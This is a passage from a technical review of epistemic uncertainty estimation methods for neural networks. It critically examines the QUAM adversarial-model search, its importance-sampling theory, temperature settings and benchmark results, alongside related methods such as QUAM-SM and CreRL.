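where $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $i$. This is the total loss on a training set that also contains $x$ with the label $k$, counted $N/c$ times. If $c = N$, the added input counts as one example, as it does in DeepLR. The starting value on MNIST makes it count as 10,000 images.

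Linear regression shows what raising $c$ does. If one adds a point at $x_0$ whose target is one unit above the fitted value, and counts it $m$ times, the prediction there rises by $mh/(1 + mh)$. For the line through 11 points:

| $c$ | Weight of the added point, in examples | Rise at $x = 0$ | Rise at $x = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 110 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

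As $c$ increases, the prediction in the middle of the data soon returns to its original value, while the one at $x = 5$ stays high for much longer. A search over a wide range of $c$ can therefore distinguish the two inputs.

In the ImageNet searches, the weight on the added picture doesn't vary widely. It starts equal to that of the whole training set, about 1.28 million images, and still equals that of roughly 470,000 images after 100 steps. If the search ran until it converged, it would probably give the picture almost any requested label, however poorly the model then fit the training data. Schweighofer and colleagues stop it after 50 or 100 steps, depending on the task. The search is therefore limited mainly by the number and size of its steps, and much depends on how far the training loss has risen by the time it stops.

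### Regression, mini-batches and the last layer

A regression model that predicts a single number can predict too high or too low, so QUAM runs one search for higher predictions and one for lower. Each search starts from an exact copy of the reference model, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient there is also zero, which gives the search no direction to move in, so QUAM first makes a small change to the constant term of the output layer.

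Computing the loss on the full training set at every step would be too slow, so QUAM does this once for the reference model and then estimates $L_{\text{pen}}$ from randomly drawn mini-batches. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that a model can meet the limit on a mini-batch but violate it on the full training set. The sampling error can easily be larger than the slack. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 across images, its average over 128 images has a standard error of about 0.009, nine times a slack of 0.001. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take 10,000 images.

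Evaluating the reference model on the same mini-batch would remove much of this noise, since images that are hard for one network are usually hard for the other. Anyone who presents a particular adversarial model as evidence should also compute its loss on the full training set, which takes only one pass.

For ImageNet, QUAM changes only the last layer, so it can compute the earlier layers' output for each image once and reuse it in every search. The experiments still took around 45 seconds of GPU time per image.

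Restricting the search to the last layer makes it a convex problem, like the logistic regressions of Watson-Daniels and colleagues, but QUAM does not use this. With fixed features, the training loss and the loss for label $k$ are both convex functions of the last layer's weights. A solver could therefore find the highest probability of class $k$ within a given slack and prove that no permitted change to the last layer gives a higher one. That would be an outer bound for this restricted class of models, whereas QUAM's hundred noisy gradient steps can provide only an inner bound.

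Convexity also helps explain why targeted searches work better. The KL divergence from the reference prediction is a convex function of those weights, so maximising it can be a problem with many separate local maxima.

### From a few models to an average

Finding one adversarial model answers whether a fitting model can disagree. QUAM's score is supposed to answer a different question, namely how large the disagreement is on average under the posterior:

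$$v = \int D(\tilde{w})\, p(\tilde{w} \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\tilde{w}, \qquad D(\tilde{w}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x, w) \,\|\, p(y \mid x, \tilde{w})\big).$$

The direct approach is to draw models from the posterior and average their divergences. Deep ensembles and MC dropout imitate this with whatever models their training or dropout passes produce. *Importance sampling* draws $S$ models from some other distribution $q$ and corrects for the difference:

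$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{D(\tilde{w}_s)\, p(\tilde{w}_s \mid \mathcal{D})}{q(\tilde{w}_s)}.$$

If $q$ draws a certain model 50 times as often as the posterior would, the fraction gives that model a fiftieth of the weight.

Consider again the two classifiers for the lion, with a posterior of 99% for "cat" and 1% for "dog" and the "cat" classifier as the reference model. The divergence is 0 for "cat" and 4.503 for "dog", so $v = 0.01 \times 4.503 = 0.045$. If we estimate $v$ from ten posterior draws, there is a $0.99^{10}$, or 90%, chance that all ten are "cat" and the estimate is zero. In the other 10% of cases, the estimate is at least 0.45, which is ten times the true value. The estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate is too far from $v$ to be useful.

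If $q$ draws the two classifiers equally often, each "cat" still contributes 0, and each "dog" contributes $0.01 \times 4.503 / 0.5 = 0.090$. Ten draws now usually give something close to 0.045:

| Probability of drawing "cat" / "dog" | Chance that ten draws miss "dog" | Root-mean-square error of the estimate | Limit from Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% / 1% (posterior) | 90% | 0.142 | 0.285 |
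| 50% / 50% | 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.040 |
| 0% / 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.028 |

The last column comes from the theorem that Schweighofer and colleagues give in support of their method. Writing $u(\tilde{w})$ for the product $D(\tilde{w})\, p(\tilde{w} \mid \mathcal{D})$, it limits the expected squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{v} - v)^2\big] \le \frac{4}{S}\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\left(\frac{u(\tilde{w})}{q(\tilde{w})}\right)^{2}\right].$$

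They take it from a more general published result, but for this estimator a short argument is enough. If $q$ can produce every model for which $u$ is positive, the $S$ terms are independent and each has mean $v$. The expected squared error is therefore the variance of one term divided by $S$, or

$$\frac{1}{S}\left(\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\left(\frac{u}{q}\right)^{2}\right] - v^2\right),$$

which is below the limit even without the factor of 4. A corollary follows at once. If $u(\tilde{w}) \le C\,q(\tilde{w})$ for every model and some constant $C$, the expected squared error is at most $4C^2/S$. So $q$ must not be tiny anywhere that $u$ is large.

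The ideal choice is $q = u/v$, which makes every term equal to $v$, so a single draw gives the exact answer. We can't use it directly because $v$ is unknown. But it shows that we should draw models with both a high posterior and a large divergence, and the adversarial model search looks for such models.

### When sampling from the posterior fails

For the lion, getting the standard error down to 10% of $v$ takes 9,900 draws from the posterior but only 100 from the 50/50 distribution. If the "dog" classifier had a posterior weight of 0.1%, it would take 99,900 draws from the posterior.

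In general, the error can be arbitrarily large because the KL divergence has no upper limit. Schweighofer and colleagues use regression models that predict both a mean and a noise variance. If a model predicts a different mean from the reference model and its noise variance approaches zero, the divergence between them grows without limit. Such a model can have a very small posterior weight and still contribute a lot to the average. So no bound on the error holds for all cases when the draws come from the posterior.

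That describes the worst case, and sampling from the posterior often works well. For linear regression with known noise, where the posterior has a single normal peak and the reference model is the least-squares fit, the divergence is proportional to the square of a normal variable, so about 200 draws give a standard error of 10% for any input. Sampling has trouble when there are small, separate groups of models that disagree strongly.

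The problem is worse if the draws come from only part of the posterior, as they do when an ensemble's members all learn the same feature. In an example from the paper's appendix, the target distribution has two equally large normal peaks, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the sampling distribution matches only one of them. When the peaks are 3 units apart, the variance of a single term is about 2,000, though the true value of the integral is 1. At 5 units, the variance is about 18 billion. An ensemble also omits the correction $p/q$ and averages its members as if they were draws from the posterior.

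QUAM's remedy in theory is *mixture importance sampling*. Each adversarial model $\check{w}_k$ becomes the centre of one component of $q$:

$$q(\tilde{w}) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{P}(\tilde{w};\, \check{w}_k, \theta).$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is a distribution around the centre, and $\theta$ describes its shape. The reference model gets no component, since its divergence from itself is zero. Other methods of this kind add a component when they happen to find a new peak. QUAM can search for the peaks deliberately, because finding a model with a given prediction at $x$ is an ordinary training problem.

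$\mathcal{P}$ could be a normal distribution fitted to the curvature of the posterior around each centre. The simplest option puts all the probability on the centres, but then $q$ is zero everywhere else. The condition $u \le Cq$ therefore fails at every other model with a positive divergence and posterior, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

### Counting every model the search visits

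In the experiments, Schweighofer and colleagues went a step further from the theory. They used all the models that the searches had passed through, including the intermediate ones, and weighted each by an approximate posterior based on its training loss $\ell_s$. With the weights rescaled to sum to one, the score is

$$\hat{v} = \sum_s \omega_s\, D(\tilde{w}_s), \qquad \omega_s = \frac{e^{-\ell_s/T}}{\sum_r e^{-\ell_r/T}},$$

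where $T$ is a temperature that the user sets. For an ImageNet picture, 1,000 searches of 100 steps produce 100,000 such models.

The QUAM paper gives two reasons for using the intermediate models. First, they show how easily the search finds disagreement. If a few steps change the prediction for the lion from "cat" to "dog", most of the visited models disagree with the reference model. If the same change takes many steps for an ordinary cat, most of them agree. Second, the error of importance sampling shrinks with more draws. The paper acknowledges that using the intermediate models may bias the estimate.

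The argument about ease seems stronger than the one about numbers. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/S$ for independent draws from a known $q$. But successive models in a search differ by one gradient step, so a hundred of them contain far less information than a hundred independent models.

The bias can also be large, because the formula for the score doesn't divide by $q$; nobody knows how likely the search was to visit a particular region. As a result, a region counts more the longer the search spends there. For the two lion classifiers with posteriors of 99% and 1%, visiting each once gives the correct 0.045. Visiting "dog" nine times and "cat" once gives 0.375, and the reverse gives 0.005. How long the search spends near each depends on the learning rate and the schedule for $c$, neither of which depends on the posterior.

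The score also doesn't account for how many models each visited model represents. In the earlier example of a patient's risk, 999 equally good models predicted 5% and one predicted 95%, which gave an average divergence of 0.0027. A search that visits one model of each kind gives both the same weight, and the score is 1.32, about 500 times as high. This score differs from the posterior average and is closer in meaning to the prediction range, which also ignores how rare an outlying model is. A cautious user may want that.

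The score can be too low if the searches miss an important group of models, or too high if they collect too many disagreeing models. It is a heuristic estimate, neither an upper nor a lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty.

Counting every visited model also means that step 6 of the algorithm does not affect the score. Since $\gamma$ does not change the path of the search as printed, it does not affect the score either. The settings listed for the MNIST and ImageNet experiments include no value for $\gamma$. The temperature determines instead how much loss of fit the score allows.

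### What the temperature does

The likelihood of a model with mean loss $\ell$ on $N$ examples is $e^{-N\ell}$. The algorithm also uses the mean loss in its weights, $e^{-\ell/T}$, so they equal the likelihood only when $T = 1/N$. For MNIST, that is 1/60,000, or about 0.000017. Schweighofer and colleagues used 0.001, which is 60 times as high and gives weights of $e^{-1000\,\ell}$. These equal the likelihood for a dataset of only 1,000 images with the same mean loss.

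(If the loss were the total over all the images, an unmodified likelihood would need $T = 1$, and a temperature of 0.001 would exaggerate differences in fit a thousandfold. Practically all the weight would then go to the single best-fitting model, which makes this reading unlikely.)

The ImageNet experiments used temperatures of 0.05 for detecting out-of-distribution images, 0.005 for detecting natural photographs that classifiers tend to mislabel, and 0.0005 for detecting the reference model's mistakes. By the same interpretation, the 1.28 million training images count as only 20, 200 and 2,000 images at these temperatures.

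To see the effect on the score, suppose the search for the lion visits only the "cat" classifier and a "dog" classifier that fits slightly worse:

| Temperature | Equivalent number of examples | Score if the mean loss of "dog" is 0.001 higher | Score if it is 0.01 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/60,000 | 60,000 | $4 \times 10^{-26}$ | $10^{-260}$ |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.21 | 0.0002 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.23 | 2.03 |

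The temperature $T$ sets how quickly a model's weight falls as its mean loss rises above that of the best model. A model keeps almost full weight if the difference is much smaller than $T$, and almost none if it is many times $T$. On MNIST, a temperature of 0.001 is about 30 times the increase in mean loss that the usual 95% likelihood-ratio cutoff allows.

The paper treats $T$ as a setting to tune and does not derive it from the posterior, but a high value has a practical advantage. With 60,000 images, almost any noticeable change to a network raises the mean loss by more than a few hundred-thousandths, so the untempered score would be close to zero for nearly every input and of little use for telling lions from cats.

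The weights are also sensitive to noise if they use mini-batch losses, as the fit term does. An error of 0.009 in the mean loss then changes a model's weight by a factor of several thousand, even at $T = 0.001$. At the untempered value, the factor would be above $10^{200}$, and the score would depend mainly on which model happened to get an easy batch.

But the three ImageNet temperatures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the score estimates a posterior average. All three tasks used the same reference model and training data, so they had the same posterior, which doesn't depend on the test images. Schweighofer and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the best results on each task, and the values differ by a factor of 100. They report that the search was fairly stable under changes to its settings. Still, a score of 1.2 at one temperature doesn't mean the same as 1.2 at another,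 and a cutoff chosen for one task may not suit the next.

Checking an individual adversarial model does not require a temperature. If a network labels the lion "dog" with 99% confidence and its mean loss on the full training set is 0.001 higher than the reference model's, anyone with the weights and the data can verify both numbers.

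## What the experiments with adversarial models found

QUAM's score is a heuristic, so it has to be tested experimentally. In 2023, Schweighofer and colleagues compared it on toy data with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which should come close to the true posterior average. Nobody can compute that average for images, so there they checked whether the score was higher for inputs where the prediction should be uncertain, such as pictures of things that weren't in the network's training data.

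### Toy data and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

HMC treats a network's weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior, so well-fitting weights lie in the valleys. Each round gives the ball a random momentum $r$, follows its motion for a number of small steps, and compares the total energy before and after:

$$H(w, r) = -\log p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert r \rVert^2.$$

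An exact simulation would keep this energy constant. The small steps introduce errors, so HMC accepts the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{-(H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}})})$ and otherwise keeps the old ones. In the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the unweighted average over the visited models converges to the posterior average. An ordinary training run settles in only one low-loss region.

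Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) needs the gradient over the whole training set for each small step, which rules out large networks. On a toy problem with two classes, it took about 14 hours on 36 processor cores. Its results are also "ground truth" only for the chosen network and prior, and a finite run can miss a region of low loss that lies beyond a region of high loss.

In the example with three clusters of points, neither the ensemble nor MC dropout ever predicted one of the three classes for a new point. To test whether a network could predict that class and still fit the training data, Schweighofer and colleagues added the point to the training set with a chosen distribution over the classes, retrained, and recorded the likelihood of the original data. They repeated this across all possible distributions, with 20 runs to average out bad initializations. Some of the networks that fit the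 original data well predicted the missing class.

By itself this proves little, since a flexible network can fit almost any label on one extra point. It is stronger evidence that HMC, which takes the prior into account and doesn't use the new point, also found models that favoured the missing class. QUAM's search found them too. Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the ensemble's failure to find them to gradient descent's bias towards certain features, but a simpler explanation may be enough here. Training produces an unusual prediction at the new point only by chance, while the search is designed to find one.

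On the two moons dataset, QUAM's map of epistemic uncertainty looked most like HMC's for both questions (a) and (b). The other methods estimated low uncertainty in the top left and bottom right, far from the data, because all their sampled models predicted the same class there. The DeepLR paper found the same overconfidence in ensembles and MC dropout. QUAM's map is speckled because QUAM runs a separate search for every point, and 6,400 points took about six hours on one GPU.

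The regression test used noisy points on a sine curve between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. QUAM again came closest to HMC. The other methods showed too little variation between the training points and beyond the ends of the range.

All of these comparisons rely on inspecting plots by eye. They support the claim that QUAM finds disagreement that ensembles miss, but they don't measure how accurate QUAM's score is.

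### Handwritten digits

For the digits, the team trained a small network, LeNet, on MNIST and mixed the MNIST test images with images from four other collections. A good uncertainty score should be higher for the unfamiliar images. AUROC measures the chance that the score ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random MNIST digit, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. "Entropy" in the table is the entropy of the reference model's own prediction, which requires no other models.

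| Unfamiliar images | Entropy | MC dropout | Deep ensemble | QUAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FMNIST) | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 0.966 | 0.956 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| Letters (EMNIST) | 0.888 | 0.876 | 0.924 | 0.937 |
| Many alphabets (OMNIGLOT) | 0.973 | 0.965 | 0.983 | 0.992 |

QUAM performed best on all four. Only QUAM and the ensemble of ten networks beat plain entropy on every one. MC dropout did worse than entropy even with 2,048 passes per image, which required more computation than QUAM did.

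QUAM's AUROC was only slightly higher than the ensemble's, but an AUROC near 1 leaves little room for improvement. On clothing, QUAM ordered 0.6% of pairs wrongly, half the ensemble's 1.2%. On letters, the reduction was proportionally smaller, from 7.6% to 6.3%. At a threshold with a 95% true-positive rate, the false-positive rate on letters averaged 41% for QUAM and 45% for the ensemble, though the ensemble did slightly better in one of the three repetitions. Some of this error is probably unavoidable, because a handwritten O can look exactly like a zero.

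Schweighofer and colleagues also checked whether adversarial models rely on different features, as their theory implies. They estimated how much each pixel contributed to each model's prediction, then measured how similar these patterns were across models. The patterns were more similar among ensemble members than among adversarial models, but the difference was pronounced only on ordinary digits. It was marginal on the unfamiliar images, where the theory most depends on it. The better detection scores may therefore come less from new features than from the search reweighting features the network already had.

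### ImageNet

The larger experiments used an EfficientNet with 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet and changed only its last layer. They covered four tasks:

- **ImageNet-O** contains pictures from outside the network's 1,000 classes, selected because ordinary classifiers label them with high confidence.
- **ImageNet-A** contains pictures that do belong to those classes but that ordinary classifiers confidently mislabel.
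- *Misclassification detection* ranks the network's mistakes on ordinary test images above its correct answers.
- *Selective prediction* drops the most uncertain images first and averages the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates.

The first three rows give AUROC and the last gives the area under the accuracy curve.

| Task | Entropy | MC dropout | Ensemble of last layers | Ensemble of different networks | QUAM |
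|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 0.626 | 0.680 | 0.562 | 0.709 | 0.753 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.686 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Misclassification | 0.867 | 0.796 | 0.657 | 0.780 | 0.904 |
| Selective prediction | 0.958 | 0.935 | 0.911 | 0.950 | 0.969 |

QUAM's largest gain over an ensemble in the unfamiliar-image tests was on ImageNet-O, but its AUROC of 0.753 there is still weak. At a 95% true-positive rate, its false-positive rate was about 77%, against 78% for the ensemble, so QUAM has almost no advantage for users who need to catch nearly every unfamiliar image. On ImageNet-A the AUROCs tied, but at the same true-positive rate the ensemble was clearly better, with a false-positive rate of 38% against QUAM's 47%.

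QUAM's most useful result may be in detecting the network's ordinary mistakes. It did better than the entropy of the reference model, which takes no extra computation, while every other method did worse. QUAM cut the false-positive rate at the 95% threshold from 58% to 39%. In selective prediction, a network with 84.2% accuracy would score 0.842 by rejecting images at random and about 0.987 by rejecting all its mistakes first. QUAM raised the score from 0.958 to 0.969, closing a little over a third of the gap to 0.987.

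Averaging the predictions of the models in the search also improved calibration. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. It was 0.096 for QUAM, 0.159 for the reference model, 0.166 for MC dropout and 0.194 for the ensemble. The paper did not compare this with recalibrating the reference model on held-out data, the usual low-compute remedy.

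The team compared QUAM at equal compute only with MC dropout. For this comparison, they limited QUAM to the few classes with the highest probability under the reference model and counted each backward pass as two forward passes. QUAM still outperformed MC dropout on ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A, even on a very small compute budget. The team also reports that training one more ensemble member takes more compute than running QUAM on both datasets in full. This holds for a few thousand images, but at around 45 GPU-seconds each, a million images would take about 12,500 GPU-hours, whereas an ensemble is trained only once.

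### Problems with the design

The most serious weakness is that Schweighofer and colleagues tuned QUAM on the ImageNet test collections. They chose the learning rate and the penalty schedule from 16 combinations based on results on ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A, then picked the temperature and number of steps separately for each task. Users won't have labelled examples of the unexpected inputs their model will face, so they would have to choose these settings without them. The reported stability of the search makes this less of a problem, but the paper doesn't show how much of the 0.044 lead on ImageNet-O would remain without this tuning.

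Random sampling is a smaller concern, because with 2,000 images of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.008. The three repetitions behind the reported error bars drew different ordinary images but used the same reference network and the same unfamiliar images, so the error bars can't show whether the result holds for another network.

The experiments also lack a comparison with an ordinary deep ensemble, in which ten networks of the same design are trained from different starting weights. The two ensembles they include are poor substitutes. The stronger one combined ten ready-made EfficientNets with between 5.3 and 66.3 million weights. A small network may disagree with the reference model because it is a worse model, so the disagreement is weak evidence of uncertainty left by the training data. The weaker ensemble retrained only the last layer ten times on identical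 features. Because this is a convex problem, the ten copies probably ended up close together, and their disagreement was a worse guide than entropy on all four tasks.

On MNIST the team did use ordinary ensembles. They tuned every method on a single pairing, digits against the clothing training images, and then also tested on three other collections. The digit results are therefore the cleaner evidence, and QUAM has a consistent but modest lead in them.

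Another choice may have put the competing methods at a disadvantage on the last two tasks. Schweighofer and colleagues scored ensembles and MC dropout by the epistemic part of (b) alone, but many mistakes happen on images that are ambiguous under any model. An ensemble's total uncertainty would have been a fairer comparison for QUAM. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) rank images for selective prediction by total uncertainty in *probly*, a software package with a benchmark of uncertainty methods. Even with this ranking, a single ordinary network was highly competitive on ImageNet.

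### Is spotting unfamiliar inputs the right test?

Three of the tests above (MNIST, ImageNet-O and, more loosely, ImageNet-A) rest on the common assumption that unusual inputs should have high epistemic uncertainty. In their work on decalibration, Hofman and colleagues say that strong detection of out-of-distribution inputs indicates a good representation of epistemic uncertainty. The intuition is that a model most clearly lacks knowledge about inputs from a distribution it wasn't trained on.

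Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reject the use of a classifier's uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution inputs. They argue that this uncertainty concerns which of the classifier's labels applies, which is a separate matter from whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. For example, a cat-and-dog classifier may confidently label an airplane a cat if the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs.

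A classifier's uncertainty does not always show whether an image comes from outside its training classes. Many ordinary ImageNet pictures show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier is uncertain. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores separated such pictures from pictures outside the classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Every uncertainty score they tried also did about as well as chance at detecting photographs of striped textures, a category that ImageNet lacks.

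These experiments mostly concern the confidence of a single network, whereas adversarial models estimate epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty can also fail to detect unfamiliar classes. In their thought experiment, unlimited training data makes the posterior collapse onto one model, so epistemic uncertainty disappears for every input, including images of classes absent from the training data. They also trained a last layer to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart, with a Laplace approximation to the posterior. As they added training data, the Laplace model's ability to detect other classes got worse and approached that of a single model.

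This claim is too strong in general, because the posterior need not collapse. In the linear model with $x_2 = 0$ in every training example, more such data would never determine $w_2$. But the argument does apply where the data determine the weights well. That is likely for a last layer on fixed features, which is where QUAM searched on ImageNet.

QUAM's temperature settings fit this account. The highest temperature was used for ImageNet-O, so detection of unfamiliar images worked best when the score depended little on the amount of training data. That is acceptable for a detector, but its success is then weak evidence that it estimates the posterior average.

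A deeper problem is that an accurate uncertainty estimate can fail the detection test. If every cat-and-dog classifier that fits the data labels a certain airplane "cat", the epistemic uncertainty within that class of models is low. A perfect estimate would therefore be low too, and the test would count it as an error. The test measures whether a score is useful for catching strange inputs, but it measures the score's accuracy only if plausible models disagree about those inputs.

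Later evaluations still use the test, but more cautiously. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) warns that AUROC mixes the quality of the uncertainty measure with the kind of shift in the test data. In ImageNet-O, for example, the pictures were selected because they get confident labels, which directly disadvantages entropy and may favor any method that relies on something else. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) runs the standard detection test but cites the objection by Li and colleagues as a caveat.

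In the *probly* benchmark, how well a method did depended on the task. The single network that did so well at selective prediction was clearly worse than deep ensembles at detecting very different images. The benchmark also covers *active learning*, in which a model chooses which examples people should label next. On two tabular datasets, choosing examples by total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing them by epistemic uncertainty, even though epistemic uncertainty is by definition the part that more data can reduce. Most methods failed to beat a basic network that picked examples at random.

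Instead of relying on strange inputs, one can score the predictions against known labels. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, turn each method's output into a credal set and compute

$$\mathcal{E} = d(y, \hat{y}) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{NS}.$$

The distance $d$ is the KL divergence from the true label to the nearest corner of the set. The second term penalises vagueness, and the user sets its weight $\lambda$. For two classes, NS is the width of the probability range times $\log 2$.

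With natural logarithms, a set that gives "cat" anything from 1% to 99% has a distance of 0.01 whichever label is right and a vagueness of 0.679. A single prediction of 99% scores 0.01 when right and 4.605 when wrong. At $\lambda = 1$, the vague set does better on average if the confident prediction is wrong more than about 15% of the time. Doubling $\lambda$ raises that threshold to about 30%, so the ranking of methods depends on the choice of $\lambda$, a preference that can't be determined from the data. The score also requires the correct label to be among the classes, so it can't be used to grade an answer about the lion.

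### Medical images and expert disagreement

When several people label the same example, their votes provide another way to test uncertainty estimates. Jebril, Pinetz and colleagues (2026) used such votes in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation* to test QUAM-SM, which extends QUAM to *segmentation*, the task of assigning a class, such as tumour or background, to every pixel.

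QUAM runs one search per class, but a segmentation has far too many possible answers for that. With two classes and 512 × 512 pixels, there are $2^{262{,}144}$ of them. Jebril and colleagues tried three kinds of target mask to push the network towards:

1. *Global extreme masks* label every pixel as background or every pixel as foreground, the most direct extension of QUAM.
2. *Training-based masks* are outlines from other patients in the training set.
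3. *Morphology-augmented masks* take the reference model's own outline and grow or shrink it slightly.

They then compared the resulting uncertainty maps, pixel by pixel, with the entropy of the experts' labels, which measures how much the experts disagreed. The REFUGE dataset has 400 test photographs of the retina, on which seven experts outlined the optic disc and the cup inside it. The prostate dataset, from a challenge called QUBIQ, has only 45 training scans and seven test scans, each labelled by six experts. The table gives the correlation between the uncertainty maps and expert disagreement. Test-time augmentation, the last competing method, perturbs the input image and compares the network's predictions.

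| Dataset and type of uncertainty | MC dropout | Deep ensemble | Test-time augmentation | QUAM-SM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUGE, epistemic | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| REFUGE, aleatoric | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Prostate, epistemic | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prostate, aleatoric | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

QUAM-SM has a large lead on REFUGE. On the prostate scans, it nearly ties with test-time augmentation for aleatoric uncertainty and for total uncertainty (0.58 against 0.57). There are only seven test scans, so even the 0.07 gap for epistemic uncertainty could easily be due to chance.

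These correlations are doubtful evidence about *epistemic* uncertainty. If seven experts draw different outlines on the same photograph, their disagreement is mostly aleatoric, because training the network on more photographs would not make them agree. With ample training data, an ideal map of epistemic uncertainty would be close to zero everywhere and need not correlate with the experts' disagreement at all. Jebril and colleagues accept that the experts' labels mainly reflect aleatoric uncertainty, and write that QUAM-SM improves most on that kind. But in their results, its lead over the best rival is larger for epistemic than for aleatoric uncertainty on both datasets (0.21 against 0.18 on REFUGE, and 0.07 against 0.02 on the prostate scans).

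In a comparison on REFUGE, target masks made by slightly growing or shrinking an outline gave an epistemic correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.52 for MC dropout, 0.33 for global masks and 0.32 for training masks. Growing or shrinking an outline changes only the pixels near its edge, which is also where experts tend to disagree, so a good part of the correlation may come from the targets rather than the search. A plain blurred band around the reference model's outline would help test this, since it needs no search, but the paper's baselines do not include one. Longer searches raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.73 with the same kind of target, so the targets can't be the whole explanation.

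QUAM-SM is not an independent test of QUAM, since Günter Klambauer is an author of both papers. A limited search for QUAM by name found no independent replication, and the *probly* benchmark does not include QUAM. Both teams have released their code.

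## Cheaper substitutes for a search at every input

QUAM and DeepLR run a new search or retraining for every input, and each run requires the model's weights and training data. They are therefore too slow for a camera that classifies thousands of pictures an hour, and they can't be used on a language model available only through an API. Several methods avoid the search, but each omits a different part of the original test.

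### One set of networks for every input

One option is to train a varied set of plausible networks once and reuse it for every input. Löhr and colleagues do this with a method called CreRL (credal relative likelihood):

1. Train a network with settings known to work well, and treat its likelihood as the highest in the class.
2. Choose a threshold $\alpha$ for the relative likelihood, and space the targets for the other networks evenly from $\alpha$ up towards 1. With 20 networks and $\alpha = 0.2$, the targets are 0.20, 0.24, 0.28 and so on up to 0.96.
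3. Before training each of these networks, add 100 to the constant for one class in its last layer. The network then starts out certain that every input belongs to that class. The next network gets the next class.
4. Train each network until its relative likelihood reaches its target, then stop.
5. For a new input, find the lowest and highest probability that any of the networks gives to each class. The credal set contains every distribution that stays within these intervals.

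Ordinary networks start with nearly uniform predictions, so the members of an untrained ensemble agree closely. The biased starting points, which Löhr and colleagues call ToBias, make the untrained networks disagree as much as possible. Training reduces this disagreement, and stopping early leaves some of it in place.

Evaluating the credal sets requires inputs with a known distribution over the labels. Löhr and colleagues treat the distribution of votes from many human annotators as the true one. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about 51 votes for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. *Coverage* is the share of images whose distribution of votes lies inside the credal set. *Efficiency* is one minus the average width of the intervals. A credal set that contains every possible distribution has a coverage of 1 and an efficiency of 0.

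The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 and the accuracy of the worst network in each set. The last column shows how well the sets distinguish CIFAR-10 images from those in SVHN, which are photographs of house numbers. The detection score is the highest entropy in the credal set minus the lowest.

| Threshold α | Coverage | Efficiency | Accuracy of the worst network | AUROC for SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
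| 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.950 | 93% | 0.948 |
| 0.8 | 0.581 | 0.894 | 86% | 0.906 |
| 0.6 | 0.634 | 0.862 | 79% | 0.862 |
| 0.4 | 0.680 | 0.824 | 71% | 0.739 |
| 0.2 | 0.754 | 0.766 | 49% | 0.582 |

Lowering the threshold raises coverage, as it should, but leaves the scores barely able to detect unfamiliar images. The AUROC measures how well the scores separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. At $\alpha = 1$, all the networks classify CIFAR-10 images well, so they agree about most of them and disagree about house numbers. At $\alpha = 0.2$, half of the 20 networks have an accuracy below 80%, so they often disagree about CIFAR-10 images too. This raises the scores of the CIFAR-10 images, but those of the house numbers have little room to rise further, because with ten classes the score cannot exceed $\log 10 = 2.30$.

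Many familiar images probably score close to this limit, judging by the efficiency figures. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the average interval for a CIFAR-10 image is 0.234 wide, so the ten widths add up to 2.34. Even if the interval for the right class ran from 0 to 1, the other nine would average 0.15. A credal set contains the uniform distribution, which has the maximum entropy, if all ten intervals include 0.1. If most images of both kinds score close to the maximum, one would expect an AUROC like the 0.582 reported.

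The threshold itself is also a problem. Löhr and colleagues define the likelihood as a product over all training examples, so $\alpha = 0.2$ allows the total log-likelihood to drop by at most 1.61. A misclassified image has a loss of at least $\log 2 = 0.69$, so three misclassified training images would exclude a network if the reference network is nearly certain of their labels. A network that stopped training early and gets half of the test images wrong can't meet this threshold.

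The accuracies would make sense if the threshold applied to the likelihood per image. The *mean* loss could then rise by 1.61, compared with a loss of 2.30 for guessing among ten classes. This allows 50,000 times the increase that a threshold on the likelihood of the whole training set would, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If so, the networks that spoil detection at $\alpha = 0.2$ are not statistically plausible, and their disagreement reflects unfinished training. The fall in AUROC would then be little evidence of how a properly defined plausible set would perform.

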